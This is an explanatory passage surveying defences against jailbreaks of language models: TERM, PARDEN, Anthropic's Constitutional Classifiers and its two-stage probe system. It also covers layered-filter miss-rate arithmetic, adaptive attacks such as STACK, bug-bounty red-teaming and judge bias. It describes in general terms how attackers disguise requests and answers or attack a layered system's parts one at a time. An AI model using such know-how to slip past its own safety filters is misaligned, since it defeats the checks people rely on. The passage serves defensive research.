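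It isn't clear why TERM works. When Dang and colleagues let it weaken the layer's contribution but not reverse it, 58% of attacks on Llama still succeeded, almost as many as with no defence, so the benefit depends on the reversal. They show that TERM moves the model's vectors towards refusal for harmful prompts and away from it for harmless ones, but they do not explain how reversing one layer does both. They chose the layer by how well its entropy separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems, which differ in many ways besides harm.

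### Checking the answer

An output filter may have ordinary text to check even when the input filter received a disguised request. If someone misspells a harmful request, the model may still interpret it correctly and answer in normal prose. Similarly, an adversarial suffix usually doesn't appear in the answer.

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, check a model's answer by asking the model to repeat it. If the model refuses, the user gets the refusal instead of the answer. The system detects refusals by scoring how many short word sequences the model's response shares with the original answer. For Llama 2 7B, the average score was 0.95 for harmless answers and 0.44 for harmful ones.

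At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful answers, PARDEN flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, or about 11 of 552. When the same model was asked whether its answer was harmful, it flagged 24.8% of harmless answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's training, which taught it to refuse to produce harmful text but not to classify text. A model repeating an answer also has the whole text as input, whereas a model writing one commits to an opening before any harmful content exists.

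The system doesn't need the full repeat. Stopping after 60 tokens worked slightly better than repeating everything, because copying errors build up in long texts. (The model still reads the entire answer before it starts.)

PARDEN depends on the model refusing to repeat harmful answers. Mistral 7B, which had little safety training, repeated harmful answers as readily as harmless ones. In most tests with this model, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful answers also flagged every harmless one. PARDEN also missed answers that were harmful only because of their purpose, such as fake product reviews. Because models repeat gibberish badly, a strange but harmless answer could cause a false alarm.

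### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input filter that checks requests and an output filter that checks answers. The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write training examples, and the developers translate some of them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train both filters on the results.

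Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the cheaper version that followed.

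Anthropic tested the version that needs less computation on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The filters increased computation by 23.7%.

The system did worse in a public trial in February 2025. Over a week, 339 participants who got past at least one question held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four people got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Some of the successful participants made the model disguise its answer, so the output filter, like the input filter, had to recognise disguised text. Anthropic notes that an automatic grader gave participants feedback that a real attacker would not have.

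An attacker who disguises a request to get past the filters may also get a much worse answer. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such methods on Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science exam fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two scores suggests that other disguises might reduce accuracy less.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues designed their two-stage system partly to deal with disguised answers. Reading each answer together with its request improved detection but took 50% more computation than the separate filters, so they added a first stage that needs little computation. In the final version, this stage is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers from inside the model and turns it into an estimate of harm. The model has already calculated those numbers, so the probe adds almost no extra work. It sent 5.5%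 of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

Paid testers attacked each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters |
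|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for request and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

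The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

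The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. In the direct comparison above, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a service blocks a request if either of two checks flags it, and each check misses 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both miss the same request 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss the same 10%, and the additional check achieves nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the combined miss rate is

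$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If $m$ is 10% and $\rho$ is 0.5, the result is 5.5%, so more than half of what one check misses also gets past the other.

Combining checks that work differently is better than running two similar filters. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, while pairing two classifiers helped only modestly.

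When one check decides whether another runs, the service catches a harmful request only if both flag it. If the first check misses 2% of harmful requests and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the service catches 88.2% (98% of 90%) and misses 11.8%, which is more than either check would miss alone. This design saves money and reduces false alarms, but the cheap first check has to flag nearly everything harmful. The researchers therefore set the first stage of their two-stage system to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

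### Tests that adjust to the defence

These calculations assume that harmful requests arrive at random. A determined attacker will keep looking for a request that every check misses, and may learn from each failure, so average miss rates on a fixed set of prompts can be badly misleading. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) defeated a layered system by attacking its parts one at a time, and warn that tests using only existing attacks can overestimate how secure such systems are.

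In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Neither Chua and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues has run one, and both list it as future work. Their low attack success rates show how well HARC and TERM stop attacks that were not designed against them.

Anthropic's human testers could see what the system blocked and change their attacks, but testers with limited time and skill can still miss a weakness. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

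Rewards give outsiders a reason to run such tests and report what they find. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its 2025 prototype and paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who completed the public trial. HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security reports, supported the 2026 tests as well. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the newer system.

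Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged during the public trial. It says that in a live service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, and retrain the filters to stop a new attack. Tests on fixed filters don't measure the benefit of quick repairs, which limit how long an attack is useful. OpenAI, for example, widened its block on repeated words within five days of Dropbox's report.

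### How judges change the reported rate

The success rates reported for these defences also depend on the judge. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six automated judging methods with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 answers. Five of the methods need a language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that only the methods differed.

The most accurate method, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the larger set and 95.2% of the smaller one. The larger set came from the same team as JADES, which might have favoured the method, but JADES also came first on the smaller set.

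In the smaller set, people judged 73 of the 330 answers to be successful attacks, or 22%. Mu's figures imply that a method called JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, counted about 85, or 26%. The two rates are close because the method's errors largely cancelled out. It wrongly counted about 30 answers as successes and missed about 18 real ones.

They cancel less well when a defence is strong. If the true success rate is $a$, a judge recognises a share $s$ of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share $f$ of failed attacks as successes, the reported rate is

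$$sa + f(1-a)$$

On the larger set, JADES wrongly marked 5.8% of failed attacks as successful ($f$ = 5.8%). At that rate, a defence that stopped every attack would appear to let 5.8% through, more than the 4.4% Anthropic reported in 2025 with a different judge. The real error would probably be smaller, because a strong defence produces many plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

Researchers also set different standards for success. Chua and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a language model judged that the answer complied with the harmful intent. Cunningham and colleagues required the answer to have at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. A vague but willing reply could therefore count as a successful attack on HARC but not on Anthropic's filters.
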